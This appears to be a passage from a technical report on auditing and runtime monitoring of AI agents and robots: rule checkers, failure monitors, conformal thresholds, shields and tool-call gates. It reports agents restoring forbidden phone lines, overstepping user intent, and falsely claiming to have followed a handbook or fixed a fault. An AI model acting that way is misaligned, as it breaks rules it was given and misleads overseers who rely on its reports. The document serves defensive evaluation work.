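The symbol $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step from the current one to the end of the run", and $\forall \ell$ means "for every phone line $\ell$". $e(\ell)$ is true at a step if a record returned to the agent has shown that the contract for that line has ended. The arrow means "implies", $\neg$ means "not", and $\mathrm{Exec}(\mathrm{resume}(\ell))$ means that the command to restore the line is carried out. The formula means that once a record has shown that a line's contract has ended, the agent never restores that line during the rest of the run.

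A short program can evaluate this formula on a finished log. An equivalent backward-looking version requires that, whenever the agent restores a line, no record up to that step has shown an ended contract. This version can be checked just before the action, which is when a gate must run its check.

The formula concerns what the records showed, which may differ from the truth. If the database were out of date, the agent could obey the rule and still restore a line whose contract had ended. No program that reads only the log could detect this, because the log would look the same if the contract were still running. Huang proves more generally that a checker can always be right about a property only if any two runs it cannot tell apart either both have the property or both lack it.

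### A successful run that broke the rule

In run b183c7f2, the agent looked up a suspended line at steps 9 and 10 and read that its contract had ended on 31 January 2025, before the simulated date of 25 February. The customer paid an overdue bill, and at step 28 the agent restored the line, which the policy forbids. At step 37 it handed the customer over to a person. The benchmark required only the handover, so it gave the run full marks.

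This happened in other runs too. The agent broke the contract rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied, and the benchmark passed 22 of those 30. The 30 out of 32 figure is a suite claim and a weak basis for estimating how often the agent would break the rule elsewhere. With four runs per task, the 32 runs may come from as few as eight tasks, and the benchmark's database contains only nine phone lines.

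The benchmark missed these violations because its telecom check tests only the conditions listed for each task. The airline and retail versions compare the final database with the expected one, so a forbidden change usually shows up. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 airline and retail conversations and had two people label 120 of them. They confirmed that the agent made a forbidden change to the database in 11 conversations, and the benchmark scored all 11 as failures.

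Companies that deploy such agents usually have no expected database to compare with, so they often use a language model to judge the transcript. Im's main judge, a small model, approved all 11 forbidden changes, whether or not it was given the policy. The strongest judge approved 6 without the policy. With the policy it rejected all 11, but it also rejected most of the conversations that the human labellers considered correct.

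Comparing databases can also miss skipped checks. Suppose an airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, and a customer asks to cancel a flight they say they booked this morning. If the agent cancels it without looking up the booking date and the customer was telling the truth, the final database is correct. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, looked for skipped checks in airline runs by six models. Depending on the model, in 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent tried to change data, it skipped a required check but still reached the correct final state. A dishonest customer could exploit such omissions, and an auditor can find them only by reading the steps.

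### Adding the methods one at a time

Huang added three methods to the outcome check and counted how many runs at least one method had flagged:

| Method added | What it looks for | Runs it flags | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | The wrong ending | 231 | 231 |
| Rule checker | A broken rule anywhere in the log | 338 | 391 |
| Support check | An action that the agent's own information did not support | 117 | 401 |
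| Trained monitor | Patterns that usually come before a failed outcome | 183 | 407 |

The rule checker's total leaves out the rule against mixing text and tool calls. With that rule included, the checker would have flagged nearly every run. Four other rules account for 307 of the 540 violations, and Huang could apply them only by using the benchmark's hidden record of what was wrong with the phone. One of them requires the agent to check app permissions when the fault calls for it, but the agent never saw the record of the fault. Violating one of these rules shows that the agent did not follow the recommended procedure for the fault, but not that it knowingly ignored an instruction. The contract violations are much clearer, because the agent had read the end date.

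The support check catches a failure that the rules miss. In one run, the agent read that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 GB and told them they were within their limit. After several other fixes had failed, it read the same figure again, said that plenty was left, and then sold the customer another gigabyte for \$2. The sale broke none of the rules about selling data, because the agent had checked the usage and the price, and the amount was below the 2 GB maximum. But the only reason to sell extra data is that the allowance has run out, and the agent had twice read that this customer still had data left.

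To express this, Huang adds a second layer of logic, based on a method from He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*. That method keeps a map of what each claim in a conversation rests on and whether later information has undermined it. An action $a$ is grounded if the argument for taking it still stands, along with everything that argument depends on:

$$\mathrm{grounded}(a)\equiv\langle \mathrm{arg}(a)\rangle\,\mathbf{G}_{\mathrm{dep}}\,\mathrm{standing}$$

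Here $\mathrm{arg}(a)$ is the argument for the action, and $\mathbf{G}_{\mathrm{dep}}$ means "for this argument and everything it rests on". The argument for selling data rests on the premise that the allowance has run out. The two usage readings contradict this, so the sale is not grounded. An agent can have every fact right and still break a rule, so a grounded action is not necessarily allowed.

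Huang checked the telecom runs with a simple program that tested two conditions, instead of building the full map. The agent could sell data only after a reading showed that the allowance was exhausted, and it could close by claiming the fault was fixed only if a diagnostic had come back healthy after the last change. The program flagged 117 runs, five for an unsupported sale and 112 for an unsupported closing claim. The outcome check had passed 71 of these runs, so in many of them the agent correctly reported success without having verified it.

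The last method is a monitor that learns from past runs to predict failure before a run ends. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) developed such a monitor and also used it to check five rules on retail runs, finding violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had passed. For the telecom runs, the paper instead used a simpler statistical model trained on the outcome check's verdicts. This model flagged 161 of the 231 failed runs and 22 of the 225 passed ones, within a 10% limit on false alarms.

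The six runs that the monitor added to the total are among those 22. According to the labels used to train the monitor, they are false alarms, and no other method found anything wrong with them. The total of 407 is therefore a count of runs worth reviewing. Adding a method can't lower it, and even a checker that flagged runs at random would probably raise it. The rule checker's contribution is more informative because an auditor can look up each violation at a particular step in the log.

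### Few failed outcomes can hide many broken rules

A developer might hope that an agent with few failed outcomes also breaks few rules. Let $F$ be the event that the outcome check fails a run, $V$ the event that the run breaks a rule, and $B$ the event that a run breaks a rule and passes the outcome check anyway. Every violation happens either in a failed run or in a passed one, so

$$\Pr(V)\le \Pr(F)+\Pr(B)$$

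Suppose good evidence shows that at most 5% of runs fail the outcome check. This doesn't limit $\Pr(B)$, because an agent could complete every task and break a rule each time, so $\Pr(V)$ could still be as high as 100%. If a separate audit of passed runs shows that $\Pr(B)$ is at most 3%, then $\Pr(V)$ is at most 8%. If each of the two limits holds with 95% confidence, the combined limit holds with at least 90% confidence, whether or not the two pieces of evidence are independent.

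In the telecom runs, $B$ was large. The agent broke at least one of the 19 counted rules in 338 runs, and 160 of these passed the outcome check. Those 160 were 71% of all passed runs, though many of the violations were skipped diagnostics that may have done no harm. More outcome tests, or a better predictor of outcomes, would not have revealed the violations. The monitor trained on outcomes flagged none of the 30 contract violations. When Huang retrained it on contract violations, it flagged 22 of the 30, but 42 of its 64 alarms were false.

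Outcome scores and compliance can also rank agents differently. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested 16 model configurations on business software, with 165 tasks that included explicit prohibitions. The model that complied most often, respecting every prohibition in 95.2% of these tasks, ranked 14th overall. An agent may take fewer forbidden actions partly because it does less, so an auditor needs both the outcome score and the compliance rate.

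### What the ledger accepts as evidence

Each entry in the ledger names a system, a requirement and the kind of evidence that would be enough. The system includes the model, prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment, and the ledger treats a change to any of these as a new system. Huang distinguishes four types of claim:

- An exact claim says that the requirement holds in every run of the system, under stated assumptions.
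- A suite claim reports what happened on a named set of runs, for example that a rule applied 181 times and the agent never broke it.
- A risk bound limits the probability of a violation, with a stated confidence and for a stated distribution of use. It is a deployment claim in numbers.
- A descriptive claim reports a figure such as the monitor's 161 detected failures. It may be useful, but it does not show that any requirement was met.

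A requirement is "established" if the evidence is of the right type, concerns the right system and meets the agreed standard. It is "addressed but not established" if a method could supply such evidence but has not, perhaps because it found a violation. It is "unaddressed" if no method in use could supply it. Part of the telecom ledger looks like this:

| Requirement | System | Evidence needed | Status |
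|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rules with no recorded violation | Original agent | Suite | Established on these 456 runs |
| Contract rule | Original agent | Suite | Not established: 30 violations |
| Contract rule | Agent with a gate | Exact | Established, if every restoration passes through the gate and the gate keeps the contract record |
| Contract rule, judged by the true contract date | Either | Exact | Unaddressed: no method sees the true date |
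| Low probability of breaking any rule | Original agent | Risk bound | Unaddressed |

The contract rule appears three times with three different results. Huang replayed the 30 forbidden restorations through a gate, which rejected them all, but they still count against the agent, which ran without a gate. The replay also does not show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

The difference between a violated requirement and an unaddressed one matters for judging the developer's care. A recorded violation shows that someone checked the requirement. If a requirement is unaddressed, it may be that nobody tried to check it, and an ordinary report of test results would not mention it.

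### A bound for a rule that was never broken

The agent never broke the rule that allows at most one tool call per message, which applied in all 456 runs. The zero-failure formula used earlier for the restaurant robot gives an upper limit on the violation rate, but the result depends on how many independent tests there were. If each of the 114 tasks counts as one test, the limit at 95% confidence is

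$$1-0.05^{1/114}\approx 2.6\%$$

If all 456 runs counted as independent, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.65%. (Huang gives 0.66%, which matches the common approximation $\ln 20/456$.) This bound is too optimistic because the four runs of each task share the same customer, fault and instructions, and Barres and colleagues set the models' sampling temperature to zero, which makes repeated runs more alike.

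The 2.6% upper limit is somewhat too low if the auditor chose the rule because it had no recorded violations. With 20 rules, some may have none by luck. To be 95% confident about all the rules without violations at once, the auditor can divide the 5% chance of error among the 20 rules, which raises the limit to $1-0.0025^{1/114}$, or about 5.1%.

Neither figure shows how the agent would perform with real customers. Barres and colleagues selected the 114 tasks from 2,285 computer-generated combinations of faults to balance problem types and difficulty. Real callers have a different mix of problems, including some that are not in the set. The bound also covers only what the rule says. The agent always checked data usage before selling more data, even in the run where it read that the customer had plenty left and sold more anyway.

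### When two sources count as one

Safety cases often support a claim with several lines of evidence, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Bloomfield and Littlewood analysed such "multi-legged" arguments in 2003. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of bad runs. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of bad runs get past both. If the second check was trained on the first one's verdicts and reproduces them perfectly, 10% still get through, so the second check adds nothing. Huang's rule is therefore to count two sources that share labels as one.

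In the telecom tests, the monitor and the outcome check flagged 161 of the same runs. If they had flagged runs independently at their observed rates, the overlap would have been about 93. It was larger because the monitor had learned from the outcome check's verdicts. The rule checker and the outcome check flagged 178 of the same runs, close to the 171 expected by chance. An auditor should therefore not treat the monitor's alarms as confirmation that the outcome check was right. The monitor can still be useful because it can raise an alarm while there is time to act.

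However, overlap close to chance does not prove that two checks make independent mistakes, because both may depend on the same log or the same reading of a rule. A second, separately written version of the rule checker gave the same verdict in all 9,120 combinations of rule and run. This is good evidence against programming errors, but both versions used the same rule texts, so they would share any misreading of the policy.

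Misreadings are a serious possibility. In Im's study, the two people who labelled policy compliance agreed on only 74% of the conversations, even after discussing their criteria and trying again. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. None of the four automatic evaluators matched the final human verdicts on policy more often than answering "compliant" every time would have.

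*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence into seven families, including tests, formal methods, expert judgement and field data. It also classifies the arguments that connect evidence to claims, such as the argument that a new system is no worse than the one it replaces. Sorting evidence this way helps a developer notice when all of it comes from one family, but evidence from two families can still share a flaw, such as a wrong label.

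The ledger is stricter about scope, since it rejects results that concern another system or another set of runs. It also combines risk bounds by adding them. If each of 20 rules has at most a 1% chance of being broken in a run, the chance that the agent breaks any of them is at most 20%, even if the violations tend to occur together. The ledger does not determine whether 20% is acceptable or which violations matter most. Those judgements belong in the safety case, which can use the ledger as its register of evidence.

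### The 49 runs that nothing flagged

No method flagged the remaining 49 runs, but this does not show that the agent complied in them, because each method detects only its own kind of failure. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass every check on individual steps and still break the policy as a whole. For instance, an agent that sells 1.5 GB of data twice would pass a check that compares each sale with the 2 GB limit, although the total is 3 GB. Huang gives a harder case, in which someone gives an agent only true facts but selects them to mislead it. The agent's action then breaks no written rule, and its premises are still true. To catch this, someone would first have to write a requirement about where the facts came from and what was left out.

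The checkers can also be wrong about the failures they do target. Those used on the telecom runs were mostly simplified versions of the published methods, and a language model rather than a person audited the two conditions in the support check. Such details can matter a lot. Rabinovich and colleagues had two models write programs to find skipped checks in about 400 airline runs that a person had labelled. One program matched the labels exactly. The other flagged 17% to 20% of the runs, although the person had found skipped checks in only 7%.

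The agent is also old. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so the telecom results don't show how often a current model breaks its rules. Newer models have shown the same kinds of failure, though. *MANTRA* (2026) ran six models on 285 tasks and checked their steps, and none reached very high compliance with the procedures. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests whether agents follow a long company handbook, GPT-5.5 carried out an employee's full departure process in every examined trial of a task where it should have stopped and asked. In nearly all failed runs, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken.

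When someone finds a missing rule, old runs can be checked against it if their logs were stored. Rereading every log for every new rule takes a lot of computation, so Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, had a model write one factual summary of each run without seeing any rules. Another copy of the model then checked each rule against the summary alone. For eight rules on long runs, this used about a fifth as many tokens as rereading the logs. It was also at least as accurate as having the same model reread the logs on all eight sets of rules tested, and significantly more accurate on four. For some rules that forbid a single action, a simple program that extracted the tool calls did better than the summaries. The summaries also missed evidence in long tool outputs and in the text of messages, so a developer who keeps only the summaries may be unable to check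 a rule about what the agent told customers.

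## Monitoring and enforcement while the system runs

An auditor reading a log can find a forbidden action only after the agent has taken it. A program that checks the same rule during the run can raise an alarm in time or block the action. This is usually called runtime verification, which Im describes as monitoring an execution against a specification while the system runs. Developers also use runtime checks that aren't based on a written rule, such as detectors of unfamiliar camera images. The table compares four common kinds of check.

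| Check | What goes in | What it computes | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule monitor | Events and measurements so far | Whether they satisfy a written rule | True, false or undecided | It can judge only what the sensors or logs show |
| Detector of unfamiliar input | Sensor data or the network's internal values | A score to compare with a threshold | Alarm or no alarm | A familiar input can still cause a mistake |
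| Switch or shield | The system's state and its next action | Whether a safe response is still possible | The same action, a changed one or a simpler controller | It relies on assumptions about brakes, sensors and people |
| Gate on tool calls | A proposed call and current records | Whether the rules permit the call | Allow or refuse | It cannot make the agent do anything |

### Rules on an unfinished run

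Suppose a warehouse vehicle must always stay at least 2 metres away from people. If it comes closer than that to someone, the monitor's verdict becomes permanently false. Until then the verdict is undecided, because the vehicle could still break the rule. If the rule is instead that the vehicle must reach the loading bay at some point, the verdict is undecided until it arrives and true from then on.

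Some rules, such as "whenever a worker calls the vehicle, it shall eventually come", cannot be settled by any finite run. If the vehicle has not come yet, it may still do so, and if it has come every time so far, it may not come the next time. A monitor for this rule would report "undecided" for ever and never raise an alarm. If the rule set a five-minute deadline, the monitor could report a violation as soon as the vehicle missed it. More generally, Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, argues that many safety requirements can be expressed over finite runs, while requirements about progress may need infinite ones. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, add that a monitor also can't check a property that depends on a hidden physical state or takes too long to compute.

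Signal temporal logic applies rules about time to measurements such as distance and speed. It also gives a number, called robustness, that shows by how much a run satisfies or breaks a rule. For the 2-metre rule, robustness is the smallest margin at any time in the run:

$$\rho=\min_t\,\big(d(t)-2\big)$$

Here $d(t)$ is the distance to the nearest person in metres. If the readings are 5.0, 3.2, 2.4 and 2.9, the margins are 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9, so the robustness is 0.4 metres. A fifth reading of 1.7 would lower it to −0.3. In the usual interpretation, which *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) sets out, a positive value means the run satisfies the rule, a negative value means it breaks the rule, and zero is inconclusive. On an unfinished run, 0.4 is only the margin so far, and later readings can lower it but not raise it. The vehicle can use this margin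 as a warning, for example by slowing down when it drops below half a metre.

The robustness value depends on how often the sensor takes a reading. Suppose the readings come one second apart and the distance can change by up to 2 metres per second. Between the readings of 2.4 and 2.9 metres, the distance could have fallen to 1.65 metres and risen again, and the monitor would still report 0.4. If the same two readings were half a second apart, the distance could not have fallen below 2.15 metres. An auditor therefore needs the sampling rate as well as the robustness value.

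A developer can avoid undecided verdicts by writing rules that refer only to the past, such as "if the vehicle is moving, nobody has been within 2 metres during the last three seconds". *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) uses such rules because they need only a limited stretch of past data and no predictions. Developers can also use the same specification before and after deployment. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes work by Elkoussy and Perez in which one temporal-logic specification scores finished runs and blocks any call that would already violate it.

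A monitor that evaluates its rule perfectly can still raise false alarms if the rule is too broad. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded agent runs against temporal-logic policies. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), the generic rules in that study fired on 29.3% of the harmless runs.

### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Developers use scores to detect images unlike anything the network can handle, because nobody can write a temporal-logic rule for that condition. For the restaurant robot, a detector might store the network's internal values for every training image. It then measures how far a new image's values are from the nearest stored ones and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Other detectors use the network's confidence in its answer, or measure how badly a second network, trained to reconstruct familiar images,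 reconstructs the new one.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things such monitors can check: whether the system is inside its operational design domain, whether the input resembles the training data, and whether this particular model is likely to get the input wrong. These checks can give different results. For example, a robot may stop correctly for a person in a costume that never appeared in its training data, then miss someone in ordinary clothes who is partly hidden by a chair. The paper cites earlier work showing that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error. A detector's record should therefore show how many of the model's mistakes it caught, as well as how many unfamiliar images.

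Recent monitors for robot arms often try to predict failure directly, from a score that tends to rise when a run is going wrong. Comparing their published results takes care, because researchers count alarms differently. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) counts a failure as detected only if the score exceeds the threshold at or after the time the fault begins. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) counts an alarm at any point in a failed run as a detection. It ranks detectors by speed only if they flag at least 40% of failed runs and raise no alarm on at least 40% of successful runs, because a detector that raises an alarm immediately on every run would be as fast as possible but useless.

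### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a known false-alarm rate, without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. In the simplest case, shown in the surgical-robot study, the threshold for each task was the highest score reached in any of 19 successful runs.

The argument for this choice is short. Add one new successful run to the 19. If the 20 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, each has the same chance of containing the highest score. A false alarm occurs only if the new run has it, so the probability is 1 in 20, or 5%. In general, for $n$ runs and a target rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ maximum scores, where

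$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With five calibration runs, the lowest false-alarm rate this method can guarantee is 1 in 6, or about 17%. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) had only five such runs on its real robot, so it could not set a 10% threshold and reports no false-alarm rate for that robot.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the developer might have recorded, so the threshold from a particular set may have a higher rate. If the runs are independent, the chance that its rate exceeds 10% is $0.9^{19}$, or about 13.5%. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm meets it despite missing every failure.

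Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in use. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) points out that robot data are correlated over time, and that changes in the surroundings or the operator's behaviour, worn parts and drifting sensors can make deployment differ from calibration. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tests its monitor on tasks that were not available for calibration, so the guarantee does not strictly cover them. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) simplifies the calculation by omitting the small correction for the number of runs, and therefore calls its false-alarm level approximate.

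*Streaming Failure Forecasting* used simulated robot-arm tasks to test a monitor that keeps adjusting after deployment. The monitor raised false alarms on 8.2% to 8.9% of successful runs across most test suites, compared with 8.2% to 23.2% for an older method with a fixed threshold. But when several conditions drifted at once, the adjusting monitor's rate rose to between 19% and 37%. *CURA* (2026) calibrated alarms at a 10% level for agents that operate a computer. On runs by a different, more advanced planning model, the monitor's score still had some predictive value (AUROC 0.717), but the false-alarm rate tripled. The developer of such an agent would need to recalibrate the threshold after changing the model.

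### When most alarms are false

Even a detector with good test results can produce mostly false alarms if real hazards are rare. Suppose the restaurant robot's monitor checks one-second windows. It detects 90% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe windows, and one window in 10,000 contains a hazard. In a million windows, the numbers are:

| | Windows | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 100 | 90 |
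| No hazard | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, about 0.9%, are real. During a ten-hour day, the robot would stop about 360 times for false alarms and about three times for real hazards. The staff would probably switch the monitor off. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 safe windows.

The developer could require alarms in two consecutive windows. If false alarms occurred independently, this would reduce them to one in 10,000 pairs of windows. But a mirrored tray that causes a false alarm in one second will probably cause another in the next, so the improvement may be much smaller.

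The example also shows why a false-alarm rate needs a unit. If the windows were independent, a rate of 1% per window would produce at least one false alarm in 63% of 100-window runs. The conformal rates above are per run, so 8% there is much stricter than 8% per window.

Whether an alarm is worth acting on depends on the cost of a false one. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, derive a break-even point. In simplified form, acting on alarms pays off if the false-alarm rate is below

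$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,S}{K}$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $d$ is the share of failures detected, $S$ is the average saving from stopping a failed run early, and $K$ is the average cost of stopping a good one. If a robot arm fails in 5% of runs, the monitor detects 90% of the failures, early stopping saves one minute and a false alarm costs two, the break-even rate is 2.4%.

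Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested real monitors with two learned robot policies in simulation. They saved the full state at many points during 1,562 runs and restarted from these points 128,340 times, either letting the policy continue or first running a scripted recovery movement. They also used the logs to calculate the loss from stopping and starting again. Even a detector that caught every failure would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. The real monitors passed in 61 of 75 comparisons on the usual measures of accuracy and timing, but acting on their alarms did not reduce the loss in any of the 15 comparisons with never intervening.

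All the failures in this experiment were timeouts, so an early stop could save only time. If a stop prevented an injury, $S$ would be far larger and many more false alarms would be worth accepting. The value of an alarm also depends on the available response. For one policy, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a point from which continuing had a good chance of success, and the number rose to 34 with the scripted recovery also available. *CURA* found a similar effect in computer-use agents. Stopping every flagged run reduced the share of fully solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%, and handing flagged runs to a person or another system avoided this loss.

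### Switching to a simpler controller

For a robot or vehicle, the most dependable response is often to take control away from the learned policy. The Simplex architecture, which Zheng and colleagues recommend for systems with large learned models, combines the learned controller with a monitor, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between the two controllers. The learned controller acts as long as the monitored safety conditions hold. Otherwise the switch hands control to the simple controller, which might brake, hover or continue at low speed. The simple controller can be much less capable than the learned one because it only has to keep the system safe.

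The switch has to act while the simple controller can still succeed. Suppose the restaurant robot is moving at 0.8 metres per second, needs 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. It travels 0.16 metres before braking starts and 0.32 metres while braking. If the sensor can overstate the distance by 0.1 metres, the switch must act when a standing person is at least 0.58 metres away. A person walking towards the robot at 1.2 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in the second the robot takes to stop, so the switch must act when that person is at least 1.78 metres away. The developer therefore has to state which people the guarantee covers.

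A shield intervenes more gently, by changing or rejecting single actions while the learned policy stays in control. For a standing person at a measured distance $d$, it could limit the robot's speed $v$ so that the robot can always stop in time:

$$0.2v+\frac{v^2}{2}\le d-0.1$$

At 0.4 metres this allows at most 0.6 metres per second, so the shield would reduce a command of 0.8 to 0.6. The small braking network from earlier would still move slowly towards a person closer than 0.4 metres, but with this shield it would stop before touching them. It would still break the 1.5-metre rule, because the shield enforces only the condition its designer wrote.

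The proof is useful for an audit because it covers only a few lines of arithmetic and a simple brake controller, so nobody has to verify the network. Like the earlier proofs, it holds only under its assumptions, here about the braking rate, the reaction time and the sensor error. If the shield and the network use the same sensor, a mirrored tray can mislead both. Some systems also lack a simple safe response. For example, a robotaxi that stops in a fast traffic lane creates a new hazard. Zheng and colleagues warn that limits estimated from tests remain empirical evidence, even when a formally verified component uses them.

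### Gates on software agents' tool calls

A software agent usually acts through tool calls, and a gate can check each call before it runs. In the telecom replay described earlier, a gate rejected all 30 forbidden restorations. Live experiments can also show what the agent does after the gate rejects a call.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) added four gates to the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The tools in these tasks carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. Before each change, a gate reads the database and checks one rule, for instance whether the fare permits a cancellation. If the rule forbids the change, the gate blocks it and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try something else. With the gates, the success rate of an agent based on the small model gpt-4o-mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 attempts, and a repetition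 with three times as many attempts found almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in an unrepeated experiment.

Gates helped here because forbidden changes made tasks fail. Reddy and colleagues found no gain in the retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many rules. The gates Im tested on τ²-bench also had no significant effect.

Writing each gate by hand takes time. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model translate a written policy into candidate rules and an ordinary program check them. The resulting gates need no language model while the agent works. They sharply reduced the share of executed changes that broke the policy:

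| Tasks | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the gate, but the estimated share of airline tasks it would complete in all four attempts rose from 21.2% to 34.4%, which suggests that the gate did not work by preventing useful activity. The violation rate without the gate depends on how one reads the policy. If a customer's single "yes" can cover several announced changes, that rate is 36.8% for the airline agent instead of 66.3%, and the gate still reduces it to 2.6%.

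Some policies are too vague to enforce with fixed rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate that is itself a language model and checks a coding agent's commands before they run on the user's computer. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which might sway its verdict. A quick check screens each command, and a slower one reconsiders those it flags. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions, the gate wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gate had correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user.

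If one call in 10,000 were dangerous, only about 2% of blocks would be justified at these rates. Unjustified blocks are more tolerable here than in a robot that keeps stopping, because a blocked agent can usually try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user.

The alternative to an automated gate is often a person who reviews approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one approval request during each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the gate blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Among real sessions that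 Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the gate. Users had chosen their own mode, so other differences between them may explain part of this difference.

### Actions that a gate cannot cause

A gate can block an action but cannot make the agent take a required one. Suppose an agent has to tell customers about a fee before it closes their case. A gate can block the closure until the agent has sent the message, which turns the duty into a condition on a later action. But if the agent never tries to close the case, the gate never runs, and the customer may never hear about the fee. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted plan and failed all five attempts.

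Gopinath expresses the two requirements as limits on the set of behaviours that a system can produce:

$$L_{\min}\subseteq L_{\text{system}}\subseteq L_{\max}$$

$L_{\max}$ contains everything the system may do, and $L_{\min}$ contains what it must be able to do. A gate enforces only $L_{\max}$, and an agent that refuses every request also satisfies that limit. Evidence that the system meets $L_{\min}$ has to come from elsewhere, such as tests in which the agent completes its tasks with the gate switched on.

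### How tests and monitors depend on each other

Tests supply the thresholds that monitors use. The 19 surgical runs set an alarm level, and trials on dry and wet floors would set the braking rate for the restaurant robot's shield. If the developer records these tests badly, an auditor cannot tell what the monitor's alarms mean.

Monitors can check assumptions that the tests relied on. For example, a monitor could count wheelchair users and warn the developer when distribution shift has made an old failure rate unreliable. Monitors can do something similar for proofs. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) presents a way to monitor a learned function that is supposed to show that a system stays safe. If the function is valid, the probability of an alarm within a set period stays below a known limit, so an alarm is evidence that the function is invalid. Mirto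 and colleagues observe that classical testing aims to establish correctness before deployment, but an agent's behaviour can drift with its memory, updates and workload. Runtime checks are one way to detect when old test evidence is no longer reliable.

Alarms can also become new tests. If a mirrored tray sets off the robot's detector, the developer can save the sensor data, work out what the robot should have done and add the case to the test suite. The record should mark these cases, because they are not random draws and so cannot help estimate a failure rate.

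Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Anthropic's gate on coding runs with harmful actions inserted, using separate sets of actions for improvement and testing. Apollo shared a set of actions the gate had missed, and Anthropic improved the gate. Apollo then tested it on a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the actions the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because Apollo designed the actions to be hard to catch, 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

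Updating a monitor with new data can also make it much worse at detecting failures. The monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* normally updates its threshold only after successful runs. Updating it after every run let the high scores of failed runs push the threshold up, and the share of failed runs that the monitor flagged fell from 94.1% to 29.4%. False alarms also fell, from 8.2% to 0.5% of successful runs, so an auditor who saw only that rate would have thought the monitor had improved.

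### A verification record for the monitor

A monitor is another component that can fail, so it needs its own requirements, tests and version history. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) took this approach in safety-case templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Their templates give the monitor its own claims and evidence, along with a list of "defeaters", or reasons a claim might not hold.

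The gate experiments show that an unchecked monitor can fail badly. In one draft rule, Yu and colleagues' language model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a ban on all tools for unauthenticated users. The ban included the two tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have continued. Without the automatic checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not have worked. Yu and colleagues also replayed rules over recorded runs of the agent without a gate and found a telecom rule, from an earlier stage of development, that refused 47 of 49 calls in successful runs.

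Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the correct solution of the task. All 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. An overall success rate for the four gates would not have shown this difference.

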